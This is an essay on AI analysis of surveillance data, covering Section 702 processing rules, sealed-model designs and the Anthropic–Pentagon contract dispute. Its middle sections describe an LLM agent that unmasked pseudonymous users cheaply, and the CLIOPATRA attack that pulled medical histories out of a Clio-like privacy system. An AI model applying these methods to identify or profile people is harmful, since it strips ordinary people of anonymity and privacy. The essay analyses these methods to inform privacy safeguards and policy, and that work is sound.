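In 2023 the NSA rewrote its Section 702 procedures to separate "processing" from querying. Processing now includes "any machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize" the material. An action doesn't qualify if it presents information for a person to inspect, or if it uses the information for investigation, analysis or prevention without a person. The statute contains no such exception for processing, but the FISA Court approved the change. It reasoned that a query covers every step from search term to retrieved message, and that privacy suffers only when information is retrieved or used.

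The court also considered a classified NSA system that automatically produces smaller datasets from a larger pool. It decided that producing these datasets did not count as querying, because analysts still had to submit a proper query to see anything in them.

A year later the CIA presented its own tool. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2024-A and Its Predecessor Certifications*, the court wrote that the tool will "help CIA personnel review large volumes of information efficiently," and the government redacted the details. The tool mines and processes data as it arrives. Analysts must opt to use it when they run a query, and it then returns only information related to their terms. ODNI (2024) described it as more efficient processing "in a manner that does not involve a query."

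The *Texas Law Review* note infers that the CIA tool resembles a semantic search engine. This is a sensible guess because the tool processes data before anyone asks a question, although a keyword index does that too. The public record does not show that either agency's system uses a language model, but the legal principle it establishes would cover one. The court applied the same reasoning to the CIA even though the CIA's procedures lacked the NSA's exception for processing.

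The agencies first argue that these tools are necessary. In ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications*, officials explained that an analyst often cannot query data until software has labeled or indexed it. This is clearly true of a recorded phone call in a foreign language, which a keyword search cannot find until a person or program has transcribed it.

Their better argument is that good processing can protect people. An analyst who searches for "box" may have to read thousands of strangers' messages to find the cousin, while a search by meaning might return only twenty. The FISA Court accepted a version of this argument. It found that the NSA's smaller datasets were less likely to contain Americans' information than the pool they came from, and that processing might even increase privacy.

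This is a good argument about individual searches, but analysts will also search more often when searching takes fewer resources and is more accurate. Outsiders cannot measure either effect. Common Dreams reported that the ACLU sued the NSA in April 2024 for records of how the agency uses AI and what safeguards it applies.

### Whether a machine's reading counts

The FISA Court had said that automated processing intrudes less than human review, but it did not explain why. The *Texas Law Review* note offers a reason, which it calls human observability. It argues that information inside an automated system is inert, whatever the system does with it, but that courts should closely examine how information comes out in a form that people can perceive or feel the effects of. Under this test, an observable action isn't automatically unlawful, but it needs a justification.

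The idea builds on work by the law professor Orin Kerr, who reads the Supreme Court's cases to mean that a search occurs when information is exposed to human eyes. Kerr left AI out of the analysis because nobody can easily explain how a model reached its output. The note replies that courts can regulate what goes into a model and what comes out without examining how it works inside.

Many scholars hold that a computer cannot invade anyone's privacy by itself, because the harm comes from another person knowing. In 2023 the FISA Court gave the counterexample of an algorithm that adds an American to a no-fly list without any human involvement. The observability test handles this case well because the traveler finds out at the airport, which makes the result observable even though no official read a message. The test would also have caught the FBI's participants filter, which listed a target's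 contacts on a screen.

The objection is that a model can itself invade privacy by reading messages. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argued that using language models on this material erodes the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties. Older computers that scanned a message for a phone number extracted nothing else about the sender. A language model can read ten years of someone's mail and draw conclusions about their marriage, health and politics, which is what people fear an official would do.

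The two sides disagree most clearly about rankings. Suppose a system scores every American in the collection by how suspicious their messages seem, and shows analysts the top 50. Under the observability test, showing those 50 names requires a justification, but the person ranked 51st has lost nothing because nobody will see their score. Bambauer would say roughly the same of an accurate dragnet. A critic would answer that the system has already assessed that person and that an official can change 50 to 500 in a second, so the protection depends on a setting that the people it protects don't know exists.

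The observability test still seems right as a minimum. It gives a court something definite to check, and it would apply to tools whose makers sincerely believe they are only sorting. As the sole test it has a serious gap, because it gives no weight to how much a system has worked out about people before anyone looks. (The FISA Court may have moved the line again in its March 2026 opinion, which remains classified.)

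### Putting names back on records

Selective revelation assumes that an analyst can study a record without learning whose it is. Section 702 also relies on masking, in which agencies generally replace an American's identity with a generic term before they use or share a report.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well language models can identify the people behind pseudonyms. Their first experiment used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and handles, then gave an AI agent (a model that can carry out a series of steps, such as web searches) a description of each user based on their posts. The agent named the right person for 226 users, or 67 percent, and the wrong person for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

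These people had not been hiding, and their profiles were much easier to identify than most. So Lermen and colleagues also tested their agent on interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had partly redacted to conceal the scientists' identities. Another researcher had already identified 6 of 24 of these scientists. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 who had talked about their past research. The agent named 11, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct, though nobody can fully verify this without asking the scientists.

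The other experiments matched one large set of profiles against another. The table gives their recall with the software set to 99 percent precision. Recall is the share of findable people whom the software identified correctly, and precision is the share of its identifications that were right.

| Task | Pool | Language models | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
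| Match a Reddit user's comments before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | about a third | almost none |
| Match film fans across Reddit communities, from film opinions only | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |

The film result is low because most users had revealed little. At a looser setting of 90 percent precision, the software found 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. A larger pool of accounts makes people harder to identify, but the effect is modest. In the Hacker News task, also at 90 percent precision, recall fell only from 68 to 55 percent as the pool grew from 1,000 accounts to 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that recall would be roughly 45 percent with a million accounts.

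These numbers come from tests in which everyone the researchers looked for was in the pool. At the strictest setting, the software gave a wrong answer for about one person in 220. Suppose an agency searched for 100,000 named people, of whom only 1,000 had an account in the pool. It would find about 450 of the 1,000. If it also made one wrong guess per 220 of the remaining 99,000, it would link another 450 people to a stranger's posts, and half of its identifications would be wrong. The method is therefore much more reliable when the searcher already has good reason to think the person is in the pool.

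Lermen and colleagues conclude that "practical obscurity" no longer protects pseudonymous users. DARPA had used the same phrase in 2003 for what its own tools would take away. They note that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would, and that the difference is mostly the lower cost. Running the agent on a million profiles would cost $1 million to $4 million, which an intelligence agency could easily afford but a stalker could not.

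Language models weaken some of the older designs more than others. They do the most damage to designs that show an analyst one person's records with the name removed, especially if the records include the person's own writing. A masked intelligence report is less vulnerable because it is short, although an unusual job and a city may be enough to identify someone. Designs that release only totals, or only the entries that two lists share, give a model nothing to read about other people, so language models do not make the Yale matching procedure any less safe.

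### More searches than anyone can check

For most of the period since 2001, the best protection for ordinary people was that analysts didn't have time to look at their data. According to an estimate cited in the *Texas Law Review* note, the government was collecting almost 250 million emails a year under Section 702 by 2011. If a person needs 30 seconds to read one email, reading a year's worth would take about 1,000 people working full time. If emails average 300 words and a cheap language model costs $1 per million words, the model could read them all for $75,000.

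The rules on queries have relied more clearly on the same shortage of time. The 2024 requirement to approve and audit every FBI search for an American is workable because the FBI ran only about 9,100 in the following year. Suppose 500 FBI agents each gave an AI assistant one lead a day, and each assistant looked up 20 Americans. The assistants would run 10,000 searches a day, more than the auditors reviewed in that year. At two minutes per approval, approving them would take 42 supervisors working full time, and two minutes is too short to check the facts in a case file.

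One alternative to approving each search is to approve the whole task. The FBI did something similar with its batch jobs, which produced many of the worst violations. An AI agent's task is harder to approve than a batch job because nobody has the list of names in advance. The first search might turn up three contacts, each of whom leads to others, and the agent chooses whom to look up next based on what it has just read.

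The *Texas Law Review* note suggests that the law already prevents this. An analyst has to record a factual reason before searching. According to the note, an AI system would struggle to give one without first looking at the protected data, so a human must start every query. I think that was a reasonable reading of the court's opinions, but the claim about what AI systems can do is doubtful. An assistant that can read an ordinary case file can write a specific, factual reason for a search as easily as an FBI agent can, and faster.

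 The barrier is whether a court will accept a machine's reason, and whether anyone reads it.

Written reasons for searches would also lose much of their value if software drafted them. The FISA Court wanted them partly to make agents think before searching. An agent may approve a drafted reason without thinking, and an auditor who samples the log will find plausible entries whether or not the searches were justified.

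A model can also let an analyst do more searching without raising the number of searches logged. An analyst might run one approved query on a foreign target, get 40,000 messages, and then ask a model which of the correspondents have money problems. The FBI's participants filter raised the same dispute over whether a follow-up like this counts as a second search, but a model is a far more capable filter.

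One advantage of automation for auditors is that software can record everything it opens. If designers make an AI agent keep a complete log and somebody has time to read it, that log would be better evidence than an FBI agent leaves by reading Section 702 material by hand.

### Data that agencies buy

All of these rules apply to data that an agency has collected under a particular law, but agencies can also buy data. Phone apps and websites collect people's location and browsing data, which brokers sell to advertisers, investors and governments. The law largely doesn't address such purchases, as McKenna (2023) pointed out in *Why US agencies buy personal info*, and the query rules for Section 702 don't cover them. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Chatrie* concerned location records that police had demanded from Google, and a court would have to extend that ruling to hold that buying similar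 records is also a search.

Some agencies have set their own limits. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to query the locations of American phones. That number is small, but an agency can relax its own rule without telling anyone. Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution* urged Congress to ask how often the agency had given permission since.

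Purchased data often comes without names, and much of it reveals little on its own. One broker's file might show that a phone is on a particular street every night and at a church hall on Tuesday evenings. A second file might show what somebody on that street reads online. Linking the two used to take an analyst an afternoon, so an agency did it only for people who already interested it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in February 2026 that powerful AI can turn such "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. Jared Kaplan, another of the company's founders, gave a court the example of combining millions of public camera feeds to track a whole population in real time.

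Both were parties to a dispute with the Pentagon, so they had reason to state the danger strongly. But nothing they describe requires a new scientific advance. Lermen and colleagues had already shown that models could connect scattered details about one person for a few dollars, and an agency with a data broker's file would have more precise details than film reviews provide.

The dispute was partly about purchased data. According to press reports quoted in Restore the Fourth's *Why Bother Querying FISA Databases When You Can Prompt Instead*, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, including their locations and web browsing. Anthropic refused, but was willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Restore the Fourth, which campaigns against mass surveillance,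 correctly objected that this material also includes Americans' messages. But the company's position has some logic, because court-approved procedures govern the FISA material and nothing comparable governs the purchased data.

The government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February 2026 and barred it from federal contracts. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reported that in October it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had adequately replaced Anthropic's models. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, signed around the beginning of March, rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal information. Just Security asked what the contract would permit if the surveillance were not intentional.

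Agencies reasonably defend buying data on the grounds that anyone can buy it. It would be odd if a foreign intelligence service could study Americans' phone locations and the American government could not even find out what they reveal. But the American government, unlike a foreign service, can arrest people in the United States or put them on a no-fly list. Patel (2026) warned in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans.

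Nobody outside the government knows how often agencies search the data they have bought. ODNI publishes a flawed yearly count of the FBI's Section 702 searches for Americans, but there is no equivalent for purchased data. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, published in November 2026, Sherman (2026) was still asking Congress to make federal law enforcement disclose what data it buys and how it uses that data.

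## Limits proposed for AI analysis tools, 2020 to 2026

An AI model that can read everyone's messages could also read them in place of an analyst and report very little of what it found. Most proposals for limiting AI analysis tools build on this possibility by giving the software wide access to data but restricting what comes out of it, who may ask for it and who can change the settings.

### The five parts of structured transparency

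*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) offered a framework that fits all of the older designs. Structured transparency means arranging an information flow so that chosen parties learn chosen facts and nothing more. The idea is much older than computers. A secret ballot reveals the total without revealing how each person voted, and a bomb-sniffing dog can clear a suitcase without revealing its contents.

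The paper describes three obstacles. Anyone who receives a copy of data can use it however they like. Facts are also bundled together, so a customer who shows a driver's license to prove their age reveals everything else on the card. A trusted overseer can avoid both problems by looking at everything and passing on only the relevant fact, but the overseer then knows more than anyone else and must also be watched. The British request filter has this weakness because a single ministry's system, rather than the police, reads all the phone records.

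The framework divides the task into five parts, which the paper explains by comparison with sending a letter:

| Part | What it guarantees | In a letter | For the airline and the watch list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Whoever processes the data can't read it | The envelope | The matcher never sees a name |
| Output privacy | The recipient can't work out more than the answer | Leaving private matters out | The agency can't deduce who else is flying |
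| Input verification | The data comes from a trusted source | The signature | Nobody has made up a list |
| Output verification | The processing happened as agreed | An unbroken wax seal | The matcher ran the agreed comparison |
| Flow governance | The people with a stake in the data control how others use it | A safe that only the recipient can open | Nobody alone can replace a list of terrorists with a list of visa overstayers |

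Judged this way, the older designs have different gaps. The Yale matching procedures protect input privacy well, and dividing the keys among three agencies gives them some flow governance. But they lack input verification, so an agency could submit a false tower dump. TSA's arrangement with the airlines had almost no flow governance, so TSA could start sharing passenger data with ICE without asking anyone outside the government.

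Keeping data private makes it hard to check, but cryptography can help. A digital license could prove that its holder is over 21 without showing a birth date. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues) describes a project by Twitter, Microsoft and the American, French and New Zealand governments that planned to let outside researchers audit the companies' recommendation algorithms this way. The researchers would run tests on the companies' systems without receiving copies of them. Inspectors could use the same approach to examine a classified system.

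The framework doesn't determine which facts people should learn. Trask and colleagues note that a company could analyze its users with flawless encryption and still use the results to manipulate them. They write that one must always ask "ideal for whom?" A government could likewise build a system that fits the framework perfectly and use it to find dissidents.

### Access through a provider

Structured access applies a similar idea to the AI model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers let people use powerful systems, usually through a cloud service, without giving them the software. The developer has to restrict what the system will do and stop users from removing the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Such tampering is much harder to prevent when the software runs on the user's own computer.

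A provider that runs the model on its own servers could, in principle, limit surveillance by refusing certain kinds of question, capping the number of people an account may look up, and closing the accounts of customers who break the rules. But the provider would then see the customer's questions, and an intelligence agency does not want to show a software company whom it is investigating, just as it does not want to show an airline its watch list. An agency will therefore prefer to run the model on its own secure network, where the provider has less control.

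### Drexler's case for machine readers

The engineer Eric Drexler, who suggested the name "structured transparency," applied the idea to domestic security in AI Prospects' *Security without Dystopia*. He argued that, contrary to a common view, people need not choose between invasive surveillance and vulnerability to attack, because a monitoring system can take in data that its operators never see.

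In Drexler's sketch, AI systems inside a security boundary can access rich data sources and follow any clue, but can report only specific identifiers of a threat. Human investigators then ask a limited number of questions about that case. Strong evidence of a serious threat unlocks more information, much as a subpoena does. Drexler adds permissions that need several parties' approval, and time limits that let investigators use recent data against an active threat while older records stay sealed.

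Drexler's argument is a good one about what people would see. An analyst who reads forty messages to rule someone out also learns about that person's divorce and debts, while a model can rule the person out and report nothing. The argument is weaker about the system's power, because the model still reads everybody's data. Drexler says the design would reliably preclude mass surveillance, but someone who objects to a machine assessing their private life will think the design is mass surveillance.

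The sketch also resembles Total Information Awareness with PARC's appliance attached, and has the same problem with false alarms. A model that takes context into account, such as a farmer's need for fertilizer, should raise fewer than a fixed pattern would. But even one false alarm per million Americans would mean about 340 innocent suspects, and no published test shows that a model can achieve that rate.

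Drexler also cites arms control agreements, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect missile sites and see into silos by satellite, within agreed limits, while keeping other secrets. This supports the claim that limited inspection can satisfy even an enemy. But each superpower could inspect the other and withdraw from the agreement, whereas a citizen under surveillance can do neither.

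### A sealed model for the watch-list agency

Suppose two million people have booked flights for tomorrow and the security agency has 10,000 names on its list.

1. **Seal the model.** It runs in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that keeps its memory encrypted even from the computer's owner. The chip signs a hash of the software it has loaded, so outsiders can check which program and which model are running.
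2. **Load the data.** Each airline signs and encrypts its bookings. It releases the key only to a chip whose signed hash matches the approved software. The agency's list goes in the same way, with the signature of whoever approved it.
3. **Ask a question.** The analyst chooses from a fixed menu, such as "Which passengers are on the list?", "Did a listed person pay for somebody else's ticket?" or "How many passengers booked this route today?" The system does not accept questions in the analyst's own words.
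4. **Compare.** The model reads the bookings and looks for the answer.
5. **Release the answer.** An ordinary program checks the model's output. A match consists of a booking number, a list entry and a reason from a short menu. Counts below 20 come out as "under 20," and larger ones include a small random error.
6. **Log it.** The enclave sends the question, the answer and the software's hash to an outside body, and it releases the answer only after receiving a signed receipt.
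7. **Delete the rest.** The chip erases its keys, which leaves the encrypted bookings unreadable to it.

If 15 of two million passengers are listed and the model wrongly flags one passenger in 100,000, the agency gets 35 booking numbers, 20 of them for people who are not listed. It learns almost nothing about the other 1,999,965 passengers. Under Secure Flight, TSA receives the details of all two million.

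The model improves on hashing in step 4 because it works with readable records. It can detect likely misspellings that nobody listed in advance and birth dates that differ by one digit.

The answers in step 5 must be short because a free-form paragraph could include anything the model had read. Enough yes-or-no answers can still single out a person, so the system also needs what Drexler calls a "query budget." Like PARC's metering, the budget has to cover the whole agency.

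Differential privacy, a more exact method for counts, adds random error according to a formula. At a setting of 0.1, one person's presence in the data can make any published count at most about 10.5 percent more likely. The typical error is then about 10, which is tolerable for a count of 3,000 but makes a count of four useless. The protection weakens with each further count about the same people. After 20 such counts, one person's presence can make the combined results up to about 7.4 times as likely.

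Almost every part of the design comes from an older one:

| Part | Older design | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed reading | Secure multiparty matching | Enclaves in commercial use, including for AI | Evidence that they can restrain an agency that owns them |
| Signed data | A repair for the Yale procedures | Digital signatures, which are routine | Someone with the power to reject a list |
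| Menu of questions | PARC's appliance and the British request filter | Detailed British rules, but no published record of use | A menu that analysts would find useful |
| Short answers and minimum counts | Selective revelation and ma3tch | Hit-or-no-hit searches between European financial investigators | Published error rates for models doing this work |
| Outside log | Tamper-evident audit logs | Hash chains | A reader with clearance, time and authority |
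| Deletion | The British request filter | A legal duty to delete | Proof that no other copy exists |

The best-known commercial example of sealed AI is Apple's. Since 2024, some requests too demanding for an iPhone have gone to Apple's servers, where Apple says its own staff can't read them. The phone sends a request only to a server that can prove it is running software listed in a public log. The system shows that sealing a model is practical for ordinary customers. But Apple designed it to reassure users, and an agency might instead be trying to escape the restrictions. Published attacks have also weakened confidence in sealed hardware, so a cautious designer would not rely on it alone.

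An enclave can prove which model ran, but not that the model was right. The 20 wrongly flagged passengers will want to know why they were flagged, and the agency will have only a reason code, because the chip has erased everything else. The British filter has the same problem in court. A sensible compromise would be to keep only the flagged bookings, encrypted under a court's key, until the passengers have had time to complain.

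The design also works best for names the agency already has. If someone adds "Which passengers are behaving suspiciously?" to the menu, the answer is still short and the log is still complete, but the model decides what counts as suspicious.

### Clio, a working relative

Anthropic uses a similar design to learn how people use its Claude models without having staff read their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system. A model summarizes each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. The software then uses embeddings to group similar summaries, and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. Another model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details, and a final check removes any descriptions that still contain them. Analysts see only the groups, such as one about Dungeon Masters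 for role-playing games.

The developers tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put them in the right broad category 94 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private information, which the developers defined broadly enough to include facts about a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

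These results are impressive for studying trends. A 6 percent error rate hardly matters when the aim is to learn that many people want help with code, but it would matter a lot if the groups were "harmless" and "dangerous" and somebody acted on the label.

Clio also sidesteps the problem that defeated PARC. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding rare behavior, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it reports only patterns across many conversations. Terrorist plots are usually rare too, so the same limit would apply to finding them.

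Anthropic uses Clio for enforcement as well as statistics. Its staff used the tool to find a network of automated accounts producing spam, which the company banned. Before the 2024 American elections, some groups of conversations about politics led to further Clio runs, limited reading by staff and the removal of accounts. In those cases Clio served as the first stage of selective revelation, and company policy, rather than a judge, governed the next stage.

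Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote the questions and received only categories and percentages.

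For the privacy audit, a team at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users from the results. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the team failed to identify anyone but linked one group to a popular open source project by its distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. It also acknowledges in the appendix that subtraction can recover a hidden number. If 70 percent of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 percent show medium, the remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it exposes someone. That is reasonable for frustration but would be less so for links to terrorism.

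In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and extracted the medical history from up to 65 percent of the artificial conversations they targeted. They argue that Anthropic's audit assumed too weak an adversary and that layers of informal safeguards cannot replace mathematical guarantees, which the similar system URANIA provides. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but too difficult to be worth the effort. For a surveillance system, the critics have the stronger argument, because the adversary may be a foreign intelligence service.

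The pilot also revealed a problem with questions that require the model to find something in every conversation, because it will report something even when nothing is there. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of asking for each user's attitude to running. The model might infer that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running, because readers prefer to sit. Questions about problems have the same effect, and the tool sometimes describes conversations in the worst light. If an agency asked a model what was suspicious about each of two million passengers, it would get an answer for every one. The remedy is to include "nothing notable" among the choices. These mistakes are still hard to catch because the privacy protection prevents anyone from reading the underlying conversations.

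### What vendors can refuse

Companies that sell AI can also set limits by contract. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), summarizing a court's account of the dispute, reports that Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "mass surveillance of Americans" and for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused two days later.

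The two positions differ more than they seem to, because buying and analyzing Americans' data is largely lawful. Under "any lawful use," the Pentagon could do anything Congress and the courts had not yet forbidden.

Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on March 3, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results so far. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California found the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but it could not tell other agencies to drop Anthropic or stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

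On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1, under a different procurement law, that the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that the company "might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant one because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

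The majority's reasoning is a serious problem for structured access. A provider can enforce its limits only if it can control what the model does, and the court accepted the argument that this control is a security risk. A vendor that gives it up can't check whether the customer is keeping to the contract. The Pentagon also has a fair point about democracy, since nobody elected Anthropic to decide which lawful operations should go ahead. But the company was refusing to do certain work, as any contractor may, and the government could hire someone else.

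The Pentagon hired OpenAI. The company's contract rules out deliberate surveillance of Americans, and OpenAI said at the time that it would also provide its models only through the cloud, keep control of its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. These safeguards are clear examples of structured access. They give OpenAI more ways to enforce the limit than a contract clause alone, but they also give it the kind of control that the Pentagon saw as a threat when Anthropic had it. No public dispute seems to have tested the safeguards yet, and outsiders can't see what the Pentagon asks the models to do.

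### The Government Surveillance Reform Act

Legislation can reach what a vendor's contract cannot, because it applies whichever model an agency uses. The broadest current proposal is a bill that Senators Lee, Wyden, Warren and Lummis and Representatives Davidson and Lofgren, from both parties, introduced in March 2026. FAI's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026), an analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes its main provisions:

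- Agencies would need a warrant to access Americans' communications in the Section 702 database, whatever the purpose. There are exceptions for emergencies, for consent, and for people already under a warrant or a FISA order.
- The federal government would need a warrant to buy Americans' information from data brokers.
- Law enforcement would need a warrant for location data, even if a company offered it freely.
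- Law enforcement would need a warrant to compel companies to hand over web browsing history, search records or logs of conversations with AI chatbots.
- The government could no longer require a wide range of businesses to help with Section 702 surveillance. The 2024 law's definition is so broad that the FISA Court's own outside adviser warned it could cover landlords.

The proposed warrant requirement for data purchases would matter most for AI because it would limit the records available for a model to link, whichever model an agency used. FBI Director Kash Patel confirmed in March 2026 that the bureau buys Americans' data.

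FAI acknowledges that the bill would still let companies volunteer data other than locations. An AI company could therefore choose to hand over its users' conversations without a warrant.

Officials say that a warrant rule would slow urgent work and that they often search for a name because they don't yet have enough evidence for a warrant. *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), replies that the bill requires a warrant to read the messages but not to check whether a person appears in the database. In an emergency, an agent could read the messages first and justify doing so to the FISA Court within 14 days. ARI also cites the prosecution of Agron Hasbajrami, in which a federal judge ruled in 2025 that searching the database for an American requires a warrant. The government had argued that the searches were urgent, but they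 had gone on for months before the arrest.

This part of the bill would write selective revelation into law, but it could still allow AI tools to analyze Americans' messages without a warrant. ARI imagines a model that continuously scans the database for certain sentiments or attributes and flags people. If an agent sees only a list of 50 Americans whom a model has labeled hostile to the government, the agency could say that nobody has read their messages. A court might well disagree, since the labels come from the contents, but the FISA Court's approval of automated processing gives the agency an argument. Congress could settle this by requiring a warrant for anything software derives from the contents of an American's messages, as well as for the messages themselves.

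The bill has not passed. When Section 702 was about to lapse in June, the House left for a recess without approving even a short extension, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Bills expire at the end of a Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one in January unless it passes before then.

### Who can change the rules

Whoever runs a sealed model can presumably also open it. The agency could add a question to the menu, lower the minimum count from 20 to one, or switch to a model that refuses fewer requests. DARPA said in 2003 that "thou cannot" is better than "thou shalt not," but a technical limit is better only if the people it restricts can't change it.

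Cryptographers answer this by splitting the key to the data. In 1979 Adi Shamir published a simple method. Suppose the key is 42. Choose a secret step at random, say 17, and add it to the key once, twice and three times, which gives 59, 76 and 93. The agency gets 59, the FISA Court gets 76 and an inspector who works for Congress gets 93. Any two of them can recover the key. The court and the inspector see a gap of 17 between their numbers, and two steps back from 76 is 42. One of them alone doesn't know the size of the step and so can't find the key. (Real versions use enormous numbers and remainders, so that a single share gives nothing away.)

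In the watch-list design, the holders would release their shares only to a chip running the approved software. If the agency changed the menu, the software's hash would change, and the chip would get no data until another holder accepted the new version. Requiring two shares out of three also avoids the Yale procedures' problem with lost keys, but it lets any two holders act against the wishes of the third.

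The choice of holders therefore matters more than the mathematics. If the president can dismiss two of the three, the split offers little protection. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board shows how easily a watchdog can stop working, since it has no quorum and can't issue new oversight reports. A court is harder to disable this way. The airlines could also hold a share, but a valid court order could force them to use it.

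Officials will object that an outside holder can block a legitimate search or be unavailable when one is urgent. The holders could keep someone on duty, as courts do for emergency warrants, and the software could allow an emergency release that alerts all of them at once. Congress could also write these duties into law, which would address the complaint that a private company was overruling elected officials.

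A more serious limit of a split key is that it protects only data the agency has never held in readable form. An airline can encrypt its bookings before sharing them, but the NSA gathers its own data, and an agency that buys a broker's file gets a readable copy. Either agency could run any model on that data, including one that a developer has released for anyone to download. Bluemke and colleagues note that a developer who releases a model openly has no technical way to prevent unethical uses of it. Controls on a model therefore work only while an agency needs that particular model. Most of the effort is better put into controls on the data, because they work whichever model the agency chooses.

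Public logs would help with the data that agencies receive from companies. An agency could publish its software's hash, its menu of questions and a daily count of each type without naming anyone under investigation. The airlines' computers could then send bookings only to listed software, just as iPhones send data only to Apple servers running listed software, so an agency that secretly changed its rules would stop receiving bookings. Agencies will resist publishing the menu because terrorists could learn from it what to avoid, and a government still withholding the FISA Court's March opinion may not publish the menu willingly. Agencies could instead show it to the court and Congress and publish only its hash, so that everyone would at least know when it had changed.

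Warrants cover cases that encryption can't, including data an agency already holds, but they are much easier to ignore because a warrant requirement doesn't physically stop a search. The two work best together, as when decryption requires a key share held by the judge who signs the warrant, so an analyst can't read the data without the judge.

An agency could still run a second, unsealed system alongside the approved one. Checking the approved system's keys and logs would not reveal the second system, which could go unnoticed for years, as the FBI's participants filter did. Inspectors would therefore need the right to visit without warning, see every tool in use and ask where its data came from.
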